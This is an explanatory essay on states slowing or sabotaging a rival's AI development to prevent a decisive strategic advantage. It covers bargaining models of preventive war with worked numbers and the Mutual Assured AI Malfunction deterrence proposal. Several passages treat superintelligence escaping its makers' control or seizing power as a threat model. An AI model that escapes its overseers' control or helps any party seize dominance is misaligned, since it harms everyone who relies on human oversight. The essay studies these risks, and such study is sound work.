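# Targeting a rival's AI to prevent a decisive strategic advantage

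## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what it means to target a rival's AI

A state targets a rival's AI when it acts to slow, damage or stop the rival's AI development. It may refuse to sell the rival computer chips, spy on its laboratories, sabotage its work or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Security analysts discuss such actions mainly because of the fear that the country with the best AI could become too strong for anyone to resist, and could then stay that way. They call that position a decisive strategic advantage. A state that sees a rival approaching this position has a reason to act early, while it can still stop the rival from reaching it.

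Suppose two states, A and B, both have nuclear weapons, and A's best AI systems are about eight months ahead of B's. B has lived with trailing A in other technologies, so the gap alone need not alarm it. But B's analysts notice that A has begun using its AI to research the next generation of AI. They worry that an eight-month lead will soon amount to years of ordinary progress, that A will then be able to dictate terms, and that B will never catch up. B has to decide whether to wait, even though it may be wrong about what AI can do, how far ahead A is, or what A would do with the power.

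Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of months could matter a great deal, because in a period of very fast progress "mere months" might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him alongside others who hold that, past a certain point, the leader could keep its lead indefinitely or even widen it.

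Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the mere perception of one could raise the risk of an attack. B most fears what they call "trampling", in which A uses its advantage to threaten B's survival as a country. B might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid that outcome.

### Two definitions of the advantage

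In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first explicit definition of a decisive strategic advantage: a level of technological and other advantages high enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The holder could be a state or an AI system acting for itself.

Patell and Guest use another definition, from a then-forthcoming manuscript by Coates. Under this definition, a state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely.

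Bostrom's test is whether the holder could take over the world if it tried. He does not specify a length of time. Coates's test is easier to pass in one way, because the holder does not have to rule anyone. The other side only has to end up doing what the holder wants on trade, territory, alliances and arms. The test is harder in another way, because the position has to last.

Bostrom's and Coates's tests can lead to different conclusions about the American monopoly on atomic weapons between 1945 and 1949. The United States would arguably have met Bostrom's test if it had been willing to bomb Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own. This is debatable, because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a great deal of territory and much of its army. The United States plainly did not meet Coates's test. The monopoly lasted four years, and Washington did not get its way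 in eastern Europe during that time.

*Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps Bostrom's wording but brings it closer to Coates's. It notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to destroy, and may require that the holder be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. The entry adds that the advantage depends on the holder's circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today.

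A state in B's position needs to worry about a lasting advantage, because it can wait out one that will fade. "Decisive strategic advantage" will therefore mean a position so strong that its holder can get its way against every rival and keep that position.

### How capable the AI would have to be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, but writers differ on which people it must match. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since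 moved quickly to earlier dates, and a few writers hold that AGI has already arrived.

Superintelligence is a much higher level of AI capability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define it as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They worry more that it could speed up every later military invention than that it could be another weapon.

A state could have either kind of AI and still lack a decisive strategic advantage. CNAS notes that the owner of an AGI would have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The system would have to do particular valuable things more cheaply than the alternatives, and the conversion might sometimes fail. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman's paper against racing to superintelligence, observes that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if advanced AI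 spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did.

Whether an AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage also depends on how advanced the rival's AI is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), grant that very advanced AI plausibly gives its owner one over competitors with today's AI. The same system may give none over competitors who are only slightly behind. So B has to watch both how advanced A's AI is and how large the gap is between A's AI and its own.

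### What nuclear weapons change

B is a nuclear power, which makes a decisive strategic advantage much harder for A to gain. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can absorb a nuclear first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Submarines and mobile land-based launchers provide this capability because an attacker has trouble finding them all. When both sides have it, the near-certainty of devastating retaliation deters each from a large-scale nuclear attack. This condition, called mutual assured destruction, has existed since the late 1950s, according to Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale adds that military planners have long considered escaping it through a "counterforce" attack, which cripples the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them.

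Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence does much to stop a state from forcing its political will on an adversary, however far ahead the state's technology is.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that AI might give a state a "superweapon", and their main distinction is between two tiers of advantage that could follow. With *subnuclear dominance*, the state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence still holds. This advantage could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, for example, or from a new generation of drones. With a *strategic monopoly*, the state also cancels its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so their fate depends on what it chooses to do. It might cancel them by locating the rivals' submarines and mobile launchers,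 or by building a missile defence that stops whatever they fire back.

Of the two, only a strategic monopoly is clearly a decisive strategic advantage. Under subnuclear dominance, A could win most disputes with B but would have to avoid threatening B's existence, because B could still respond to such a threat with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

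B might still refuse to tolerate subnuclear dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that superpowers will not accept "a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". That threshold is much lower than a strategic monopoly, and a state could cross it while still far from being able to threaten its rival's submarines.

### Prevention, pre-emption and deterrence

An attack by B could be pre-emptive or preventive, a standard distinction that Nichols explains in *Striking First* (2009). A *pre-emptive* attack hits an enemy who is clearly about to strike first, and states have generally accepted it as a response to a dire threat. A *preventive* attack comes earlier, either while circumstances favour the attacker or in anticipation of a threat that may be only theoretical. Nichols writes that the international community has traditionally regarded preventive war as unwise and immoral.

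An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, because A is training a model and no assault on B is under way. Writers on AI do not always distinguish "preventive" from "preemptive". Hendrycks and colleagues describe a large American AI facility as vulnerable to "preemptive attack", though they mean an attack intended to stop the United States from becoming too strong later. The label matters because B would have to justify its action to other governments, which have traditionally condemned preventive attacks.

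B might also threaten to attack in the hope of not having to. Deterrence means making a rival expect that an action will go badly. In *deterrence by punishment*, the rival expects to be harmed afterwards, as with nuclear retaliation. In *deterrence by denial*, the rival holds back because it expects the attempt to fail, as an army might before a well-defended border. A threat to sabotage A's AI project is mostly deterrence by denial, because A stands to lose the project itself. Threatening other things that A values, such as its power grid or ships, would be punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat that rivals will sabotage a bid for AI dominance.

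### The means of holding a rival back

The mildest means is denial of inputs, in which a state withholds the advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, capital and expertise its rival needs to build AI. CNAS, for instance, recommends that Washington ensure that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development. Only a state that controls the inputs can withhold them, and it may not be the state that is behind. If the leader cuts off a follower, the follower may see the policy as part of a bid for dominance, whatever the leader intended.

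A state can also use espionage to learn how far its rival has got, identify what it might later attack, and steal the rival's discoveries. Unlike the other ways of targeting a rival's AI, espionage does not slow the rival down. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A successful theft would narrow the gap without making the victim's AI any worse.

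Covert sabotage is damage that the rival may not notice or may blame on bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme. An overt cyberattack disrupts the rival's work openly, so the attacker gives up deniability. A physical attack uses military force against data centres or other facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say leaders might contemplate this if the other measures failed, but think it is probably unnecessary. They rank broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI, as a further escalation.

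They present these steps, from espionage upwards, as a ladder of escalation. The higher steps are more dangerous for a state in B's position. Refusing to sell something is ordinary peacetime policy, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory is an act of war.

### Two aims

Suppose B has chosen its means. It still has to decide what would count as success, and there are two quite different answers.

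*Absolute suppression* aims to keep the rival's AI below some level, whatever one's own level is. One example is stopping China from developing AGI, and CNAS recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to do this. The intervention would fail if China developed AGI, even if the United States had done so a year earlier.

*Relative suppression* aims to change the gap between the two sides, whatever level each reaches. The rival may keep improving indefinitely, so long as it does not improve too fast compared with the other side. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

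The same act of sabotage can serve either aim, so the two are easy to confuse. B can stop relative suppression once it has caught up with A enough to feel safe, but it has to continue absolute suppression for as long as A keeps trying, regardless of B's own progress. Using espionage to acquire a rival's technology helps only with the relative aim.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, includes both aims. It says that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage, a concern about relative position. It also says that mutual threats of sabotage may produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, which is an absolute result. If two states raced to superintelligence side by side, neither would be at a disadvantage, but superintelligence would not be postponed.

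### Who is at issue in late 2026

The states in question are mainly the United States and China, which Rendall and colleagues place at the forefront of AI development. Russia is relevant because of its nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, lists all three among the powers now seeking to upgrade their arsenals. In the United States, companies do most of the AI development, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Patell and Guest note that all of these except Meta received Pentagon awards for military AI in 2025, and that Chinese military researchers have treated the work of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. China has its own developers, such as DeepSeek, but CNAS finds that the Chinese AI community does not orient its work around AGI as Silicon Valley does, though AGI is becoming a higher priority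 for Beijing.

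## Why an expected shift in power can lead a state to attack early

B, the trailing state in the earlier example, fears what A will do once its lead has grown. This fear alone does not explain an attack. An attack would hurt both sides, and A would presumably rather make concessions than lose its data centres, so we also need to explain why the two can't make a deal.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives a general explanation of why an expected shift in power can lead a state to attack early, which writers on AI competition have since used.

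### Why a bargain should exist

Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side ($50 on average, less the $20 cost). Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting wastes $40 that the two could have shared. This is true even when one side is much stronger, though the weaker side then has to settle for less.

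The usual argument for preventive war is that a declining state should attack now because its rival may attack later. This leaves out the possibility of a deal. Fearon asks why the rising state, which does not want a war while it is still weak, doesn't buy the other side off.

He finds two good answers. The states may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may face a commitment problem. He also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne, but thinks states can usually find something else to trade.

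### Private information

If both states feel sure of winning the war over the $100, each values the war at $80, so no split can satisfy both. Fully rational states could disagree like this only if each knew something that the other did not. They could try to settle the disagreement by talking, but each gains from exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians underrated the Japanese forces and would not have believed Japanese claims to the contrary. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made winning harder.

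AI makes this problem worse in some ways. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal roughly how much data-centre capacity a rival has, but not what algorithms it is running. Spies inside the rival's leading project would help. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

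However, better information does not always prevent war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) discusses Britain in the late 1930s. As the British learned what Hitler wanted, they became more confident that he was someone they would rather fight than satisfy. If ignorance had been the main obstacle to peace, learning this should have made them readier to settle.

### The commitment problem

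Suppose states A and B know everything about each other's forces and intentions, and both expect A to be much stronger next year. B would leave A alone if it could count on fair treatment afterwards, and A would promise this to avoid an attack. But nobody can make A keep the promise. Once A is stronger, it can demand better terms, and B will have to accept them. B can foresee this, so it may attack before then, even though both sides would prefer a lasting deal.

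B may have reason to attack even if it does not expect an invasion. In Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept". What Patell and Guest call trampling would be an extreme case of such a peace, but the same reasoning applies if A would only push B out of disputed territory or impose worse terms of trade. It also applies if A is not unusually greedy or dishonest, since A may mean its promise today and still have a reason to break it later.

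Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise moderation there, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He does not claim that this fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

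### A worked example

Fearon's model of preventive war can be used to put numbers on B's choice. In each period, A and B divide a prize worth 1, which stands for whatever they are disputing. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in every later period. Both sides care somewhat less about the future than the present. If their discount factor is 0.9, a gain of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and an income of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

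Suppose that the two sides have even odds in a war today, and that war costs B the equivalent of 0.2 per period. For B, war now is worth

(1 − 0.5 − 0.2)/0.1 = 3.

B compares this with the best peace that A can credibly offer. A can let B have the whole prize while B is still strong. From the next period on, A will demand as much as it can get without provoking a war. If A is certain to win a war by then, it will demand everything. Peace would then give B the whole prize once and nothing afterwards, which is worth only 1, so B attacks.

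If A's odds will rise only to 0.55, B can still get 1 − 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.25 per period by fighting later, so A has to leave it at least that much. This later income is worth 2.25 today. With the 1 that B gets in the first period, peace is worth up to 3.25 to B, which is better than war, so the bargain holds.

The tipping point is at odds of about 0.58. Such a small shift could start a war because B's loss is permanent, and A can compensate B for it only in the first period, before A becomes stronger.

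The cost of war matters just as much. If war costs B 0.45 per period, attacking is worth (1 − 0.5 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.5. B then accepts peace even though it knows that A will eclipse it completely, because getting the prize once is worth 1. When total eclipse is certain, B attacks only if war costs it less than 0.4 per period.

None of these numbers measures how advanced A's AI is. B cares about its odds against A, which might not change if B's own AI improved as fast as A's. The model therefore gives B a direct reason for relative suppression, but it gives B a reason for absolute suppression only if some level of AI would let A win regardless of what B had.

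It can also give A a reason to hold back. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its new strength, or transfer some of it to its rival, to avoid an attack. European powers did something like this when they won territory and then let a rival make compensating gains.

### How fast the shift comes, and how cheaply the stronger side could win

Powell gives a more general condition for when bargaining breaks down. Let V be the value of the whole stream of prizes (Powell's own symbol is B), and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B can each secure by fighting at time t. The most that A can credibly offer B is the whole prize now, plus whatever will be left after A takes what it could get by fighting next period. With δ as the discount factor, B attacks if

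M_B(t) > 1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)].

Rearranging this gives

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side measures how much A's power grows in a single period. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting. War breaks out when the left side is larger. If the same growth took many periods, A could compensate B at each step, and the two might never fight. This is one reason it matters so much whether AI progress takes months or decades.

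Unlike Fearon's model, Powell's assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize, whoever wins, and this difference can change B's decision. If that fraction is 40 per cent, war now is again worth 3 to B. Even if A is certain to win later, fighting then would bring A only 6 out of 10, so B can hope to keep up to the remaining 4. Peace is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to B, and B does not attack. In Fearon's model, B attacks in this situation because A sets the terms and keeps everything that peace saves.

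The two models give the same result if A could later win without any destruction. A could then secure all 10 by fighting, and peace would again be worth only 1 to B. A decisive strategic advantage might make such a victory possible, for example if A could disable B's forces before they could respond. B would have less to fear if A could exploit its AI only through a ruinous war.

Powell shows that the same mechanism can also disrupt negotiations over sources of power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Advanced chips could raise the same problem, because if B gave up access to them in exchange for a promise, it would have less power to enforce that promise later.

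A state may also attack without expecting any shift in power if it finds deterrence too expensive to keep up. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state that could protect itself from a rival's AI only by spending heavily and indefinitely might also be tempted to attack.

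### What the models assume

Both models assume that an attack settles the matter for good. This is doubtful for AI, since A could rebuild a damaged data centre and would still know how to train its models. Suppose that B bears the full cost of war in the worked example, which is 2, but gains from winning only temporarily, before A eclipses it anyway. The gains would have to last nine periods for attacking to be better than a peace worth 1. If they lasted for less time, B might have to attack repeatedly and bear the cost of war each time.

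The models also assume that both sides foresee the shift, but in practice B would be guessing. Suppose B thinks that A may become certain to win next period, and that otherwise the odds will stay even. If war reduces B's payoff by 0.2 per period, B attacks when it puts the chance of that shift above about 26 per cent. B could therefore attack without being confident that A will gain a decisive advantage. But it has to notice the danger in time, and if AI progress surprised everyone, B might have no chance to act first.

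Finally, the models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell shows how a government might choose war even when the country as a whole would do better by settling. If winning a war would improve its chances of staying in power, the ruling faction may prefer a larger share of what is left afterward to a smaller share of what peace would preserve. Divisions within A can also be a problem, because an American promise of restraint would have to bind the companies that build the AI as well as future presidents.

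### Delaney on superintelligence

Delaney thinks that superintelligence would create an especially severe commitment problem. States usually have some reason to keep treaties, because other countries may cut trade or military cooperation with a state that breaks them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties. Delaney estimates that a country which developed superintelligence alone would be more than 50 per cent likely to gain this advantage. Rivals would then have to rely on its goodwill, so they might have a self-interested reason to attack preventively. He says his argument is essentially the one Hendrycks and colleagues make.

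He does not think the rival's superintelligence is unacceptable in itself. If its owner could guarantee to leave other countries alone and share the wealth, those countries would much prefer this to risking a nuclear war.

One reader of the essay, who had looked into the question, put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 per cent, because most of the imagined weapons would not reliably undermine a second strike. Another expected governments to see superintelligence mostly as a benign commercial product. In the worked example, B would attack if the chance of total eclipse were 50 per cent, but not if it were 10 per cent. But war between nuclear powers could easily do far more damage than the example assumes, in which case even Delaney's estimate would not justify an attack.

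Delaney suggests more transparency about AI capabilities, though he admits that a state might become more alarmed as it learned more. He also hopes for better ways to make commitments. One is lie detection, which AI might make reliable enough to show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty. This would help with private information, but it would not solve Fearon's commitment problem, because a leader who is sincere now may change course later or lose office. The other is a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. This addresses the commitment problem more directly, as long as A could not retrain or replace the system. Patell and Guest likewise think that credible restraint could keep rivals from becoming fearful enough to start a preventive conflict.

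### Fearon on an AGI race

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power enough to justify an attack. He uses "AGI" for everything from current systems to superintelligence. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

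Fearon's main claim is that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to one another. He points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy. America's enormous advantages have given it no noticeable ability to make the regime stop its weapons programme. So even if AI made A vastly richer than B, A could not safely invade B or coerce it over truly vital interests. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size and strength, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the winner may be whichever side will run the greater risk of nuclear war.

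Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to give A either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Thousands of steps would have to go right, A could not test the whole plan in advance, and B would be taking countermeasures. He concludes that the danger of a sudden decisive weapon, or of an AI-driven change in the balance of power, is not great enough to warrant intensive arms racing or attacks on AI projects. In the terms of his 1995 model, A's chance of prevailing on the issues that matter most to B would rise too little to make the bargain fail.

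In his chapter, Fearon also criticises arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it had such powers, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. This would be absolute suppression, applied to a state's own work as well as its rivals'. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own government with it.

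Fearon expects some danger from smaller changes. If AI made nuclear forces seem more vulnerable, states might respond with risky new deployments, and mutual fear of a first strike could make a crisis worse. He considers this more likely than an attack planned in peacetime.

However, B's leaders might not share his view of the technology. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching.

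## The case for mutual threats of sabotage

Fearon's and Powell's models show how fear of a rival's growing power can lead a state to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same fear could also keep the peace, which is the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If state A knows that state B will disable any bid for AI dominance, A may decide not to make one, and B then has nothing to attack.

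Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Besides MAIM, they want states to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists, and to compete by strengthening their own economies, armed forces and chip industries. The sabotage they have in mind would target a project that might give one state a strategic monopoly or escape its makers' control, not AI development in general.

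### From a rival's project to a threat of sabotage

Suppose A sets out to build a superintelligence before anyone else. If A loses control of it, the AI could endanger people everywhere, including in B. If A keeps control, its government will hold a power that B cannot resist. B's survival is at risk either way, so B does not have to guess whether A's engineers will succeed in controlling the AI.

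If A controls its AI, the danger to B is again the commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American assurance that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes would not comfort Russia. If A loses control of its AI, A's good intentions would not reduce the danger, and even A's allies would have cause for alarm. Catching up with A might protect B from domination but not from an AI that nobody controls, so the risk of loss of control gives B a reason for absolute suppression.

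B would have less to fear from A's power if A could only ever get a few months ahead. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, raises the objection that the United States and China are probably only months apart now. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that A could pull away through an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research autonomously and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks and colleagues point out in the original paper that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish an intelligence recursion from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers. The line may be hard to draw, since Rendall and colleagues think the large role of AI coding agents is arguably an early stage of such a cycle.

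B also needs the means to stop A. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states have them, because the most advanced AI depends on very large, expensive data centres that are hard to protect. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to spend time and money it needs for the race.

A can work this out too, so it has to expect its rivals to disable any bid for monopoly before it succeeds. Making a bid therefore looks likely to waste money and start a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think this prospect could deter states without lengthy treaty negotiations, as long as they all recognise their situation.

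*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published in TIME the week the paper was released, makes the case to Americans with a scenario in which China is about to win the AI race. The United States might then reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. An American who agrees should expect Beijing or Moscow to threaten an American project in the same way.

### What is already true and what the authors want

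Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and that states should work to make it stable.

Part of the claim about the present is easy to accept, since states with strong cyber forces can probably already disrupt a rival's AI work. Their governments don't have to believe in superintelligence to prepare for this. Hendrycks and Khoja note that spying on a rival's technology and planning how to disrupt it are ordinary duties of intelligence agencies and military cyber commands.

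But deterrence also requires A to expect sabotage and hold back because of it, and there is little sign of this. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he does not expect rivals to disable the winning project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, though they expect norms to change as security officials understand the stakes. The TIME op-ed is more cautious than the paper, predicting only that MAIM will become the default as nations recognise the possibility. In *Superintelligence Strategy* itself, deterrence depends on states recognising their situation, and *Against racing to AGI* concludes that they must already believe in MAIM for it to work. AI projects are exposed to sabotage now, and deterrence might follow if governments came to expect it.

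Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They think states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and they want to make this less dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the same idea when they answer critics who worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. They agree that such attacks are a danger, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. That is a good answer if states would be tempted to attack in any case. But if governments would otherwise see AI mainly as a commercial product, a doctrine of mutual sabotage could make them more suspicious.

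### Climbing the ladder

The paper's ladder of escalation runs from espionage up to broader hostilities. B would normally begin near the bottom and go higher only if A continued. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack so that they are less likely to resort to missiles.

B can also use the ladder to communicate. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a state taking stronger and stronger measures to show its growing discomfort and its willingness to go further. Covert sabotage is a poor way to send this message. If A mistakes it for a technical fault, A will repair the fault and carry on, and B will have gained some time without deterring anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence can work even if A never learns who was responsible. This is plausible, but A must at least suspect sabotage.

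### How to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM would need deliberate upkeep, as nuclear deterrence did. They want each side to know the other's escalation ladder in advance. If B has announced that it would answer an intelligence recursion with a cyberattack on the project, A can recognise the attack as a response to the recursion. Without the warning, A might mistake it for the start of a wider war.

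States should also build large data centres far from cities, for the same reason that the superpowers put missile silos and command facilities away from major population centres during the Cold War. If B attacked a data centre, the attack would be less likely to kill many people, and A would be under less pressure to respond in kind.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid hardening their data centres, even though this leaves valuable facilities open to attack. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country with a very good missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rival would have a reason to build more missiles, or even to strike before the defence was ready. Similarly, a state with a fortified data centre could pursue superintelligence without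 fearing sabotage, so its rival might attack while the data centre was still being built. Even rumours of fortification could cause alarm, so the paper suggests formal understandings against it.

A still needs some security, because terrorists or criminals might steal its AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, point out that the security would have to be strong enough to keep such groups out but weak enough for rival states to watch the project and sabotage it. This balance is hard to strike, particularly if an attacker can sell what it steals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose the opposite approach, which is to deter conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

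B must also be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary services such as chatbots. Otherwise it might attack the wrong facility, or threaten so many facilities that A could not use AI even for harmless purposes.

B could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections of A's data centres, so that it would not have to rely on spies alone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such inspections with the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed unarmed reconnaissance flights over their territory. They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI systems could do the inspecting. These could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project complied with the rules, which would give A less reason to fear that foreign inspectors would steal its secrets.

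A joint off-switch could let states halt dangerous AI work together before any of them had to attack it. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional systems needed to stop AI development on demand. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a later proposal, would concentrate most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. States could use collective off-switches if dangerous work went ahead, and would intervene alone only in extreme cases.

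Barnett and Scher say that the threat of sabotage works only if B can detect and respond to dangerous work faster than A can complete it in secret. They call the time A needs its *breakout time*. If B takes three months to notice a project and another month to disable it, B can stop a project that needs six months but not one that needs three. Monitoring shortens the time B needs. A could also lengthen its own breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as countries destroyed warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states could reliably observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think there would be enough time, because in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence.

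### Why the authors reject the alternatives

Supporters of a hands-off policy want governments to place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They fear that regulation would slow American companies and let China win, and they expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not consider this a credible security policy, because it would let rival states buy the best chips, and terrorists could get AI that helps them make biological weapons or attack computer networks.

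A voluntary moratorium would stop AI development, either at once or when tests revealed dangerous abilities such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities, and even if states signed a treaty, each would suspect the other of secret work unless it could check. This is a good objection to a pause that depends on trust, but not to one that states can enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a route to enforceable agreements, because a wary state is more likely to accept limits when it can detect and stop violations. Barnett and Scher, who want an eventual global halt, say that mutual threats of sabotage combined with close monitoring and less AI infrastructure would resemble their proposal.

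The United States could instead try to build superintelligence first, in a crash programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that reports to Congress, recommended such a programme to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that satellites could easily detect the huge facility it would need, and that China would not simply wait for it to succeed. The United States might spend a fortune on the project and then lose it in an attack.

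This seems right about a single project that openly seeks dominance. Its implications are less clear today, when several companies are building increasingly capable AI for commercial reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. If so, B might come to fear one of them as much as it would fear a government project, but would find it harder to decide when a commercial product had become a bid for monopoly.

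### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

Under nuclear mutual assured destruction, B retaliates after A attacks, whereas under MAIM, B tries to disable A's AI project before A can use the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues see MAIM as an addition to nuclear deterrence, not a replacement.

B's threat to sabotage A's AI project is in some ways more credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation. If A had already destroyed B's cities, destroying A's would not bring them back, so A might doubt that B would retaliate. Disabling A's AI project would help B by removing the danger, at least for a while. B's leaders would also be much more willing to order a cyberattack than a nuclear strike.

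However, B has less time to check its facts than a state with a second-strike capability. Such a state can treat a radar warning as a possible mistake because it can still retaliate if the attack is real. Under MAIM, B may lose its chance to respond once A has superintelligence. B therefore has to act on an estimate of what A is about to achieve, and it may sabotage a project that would never have threatened it.

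MAIM is also less mutual than its name suggests. The TIME op-ed notes that Vladimir Putin has little chance of obtaining superintelligence first. Russia could therefore threaten American AI projects without putting a comparable project of its own at risk. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

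In their 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on the nuclear comparison. They describe it as a teaching aid and object to critics who judge MAIM by the requirements of nuclear deterrence, such as reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked. They also set a lower standard for success, since MAIM only has to hold off destabilising projects for some years, whereas nuclear deterrence has to keep preventing nuclear war.

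### Is it really deterrence?

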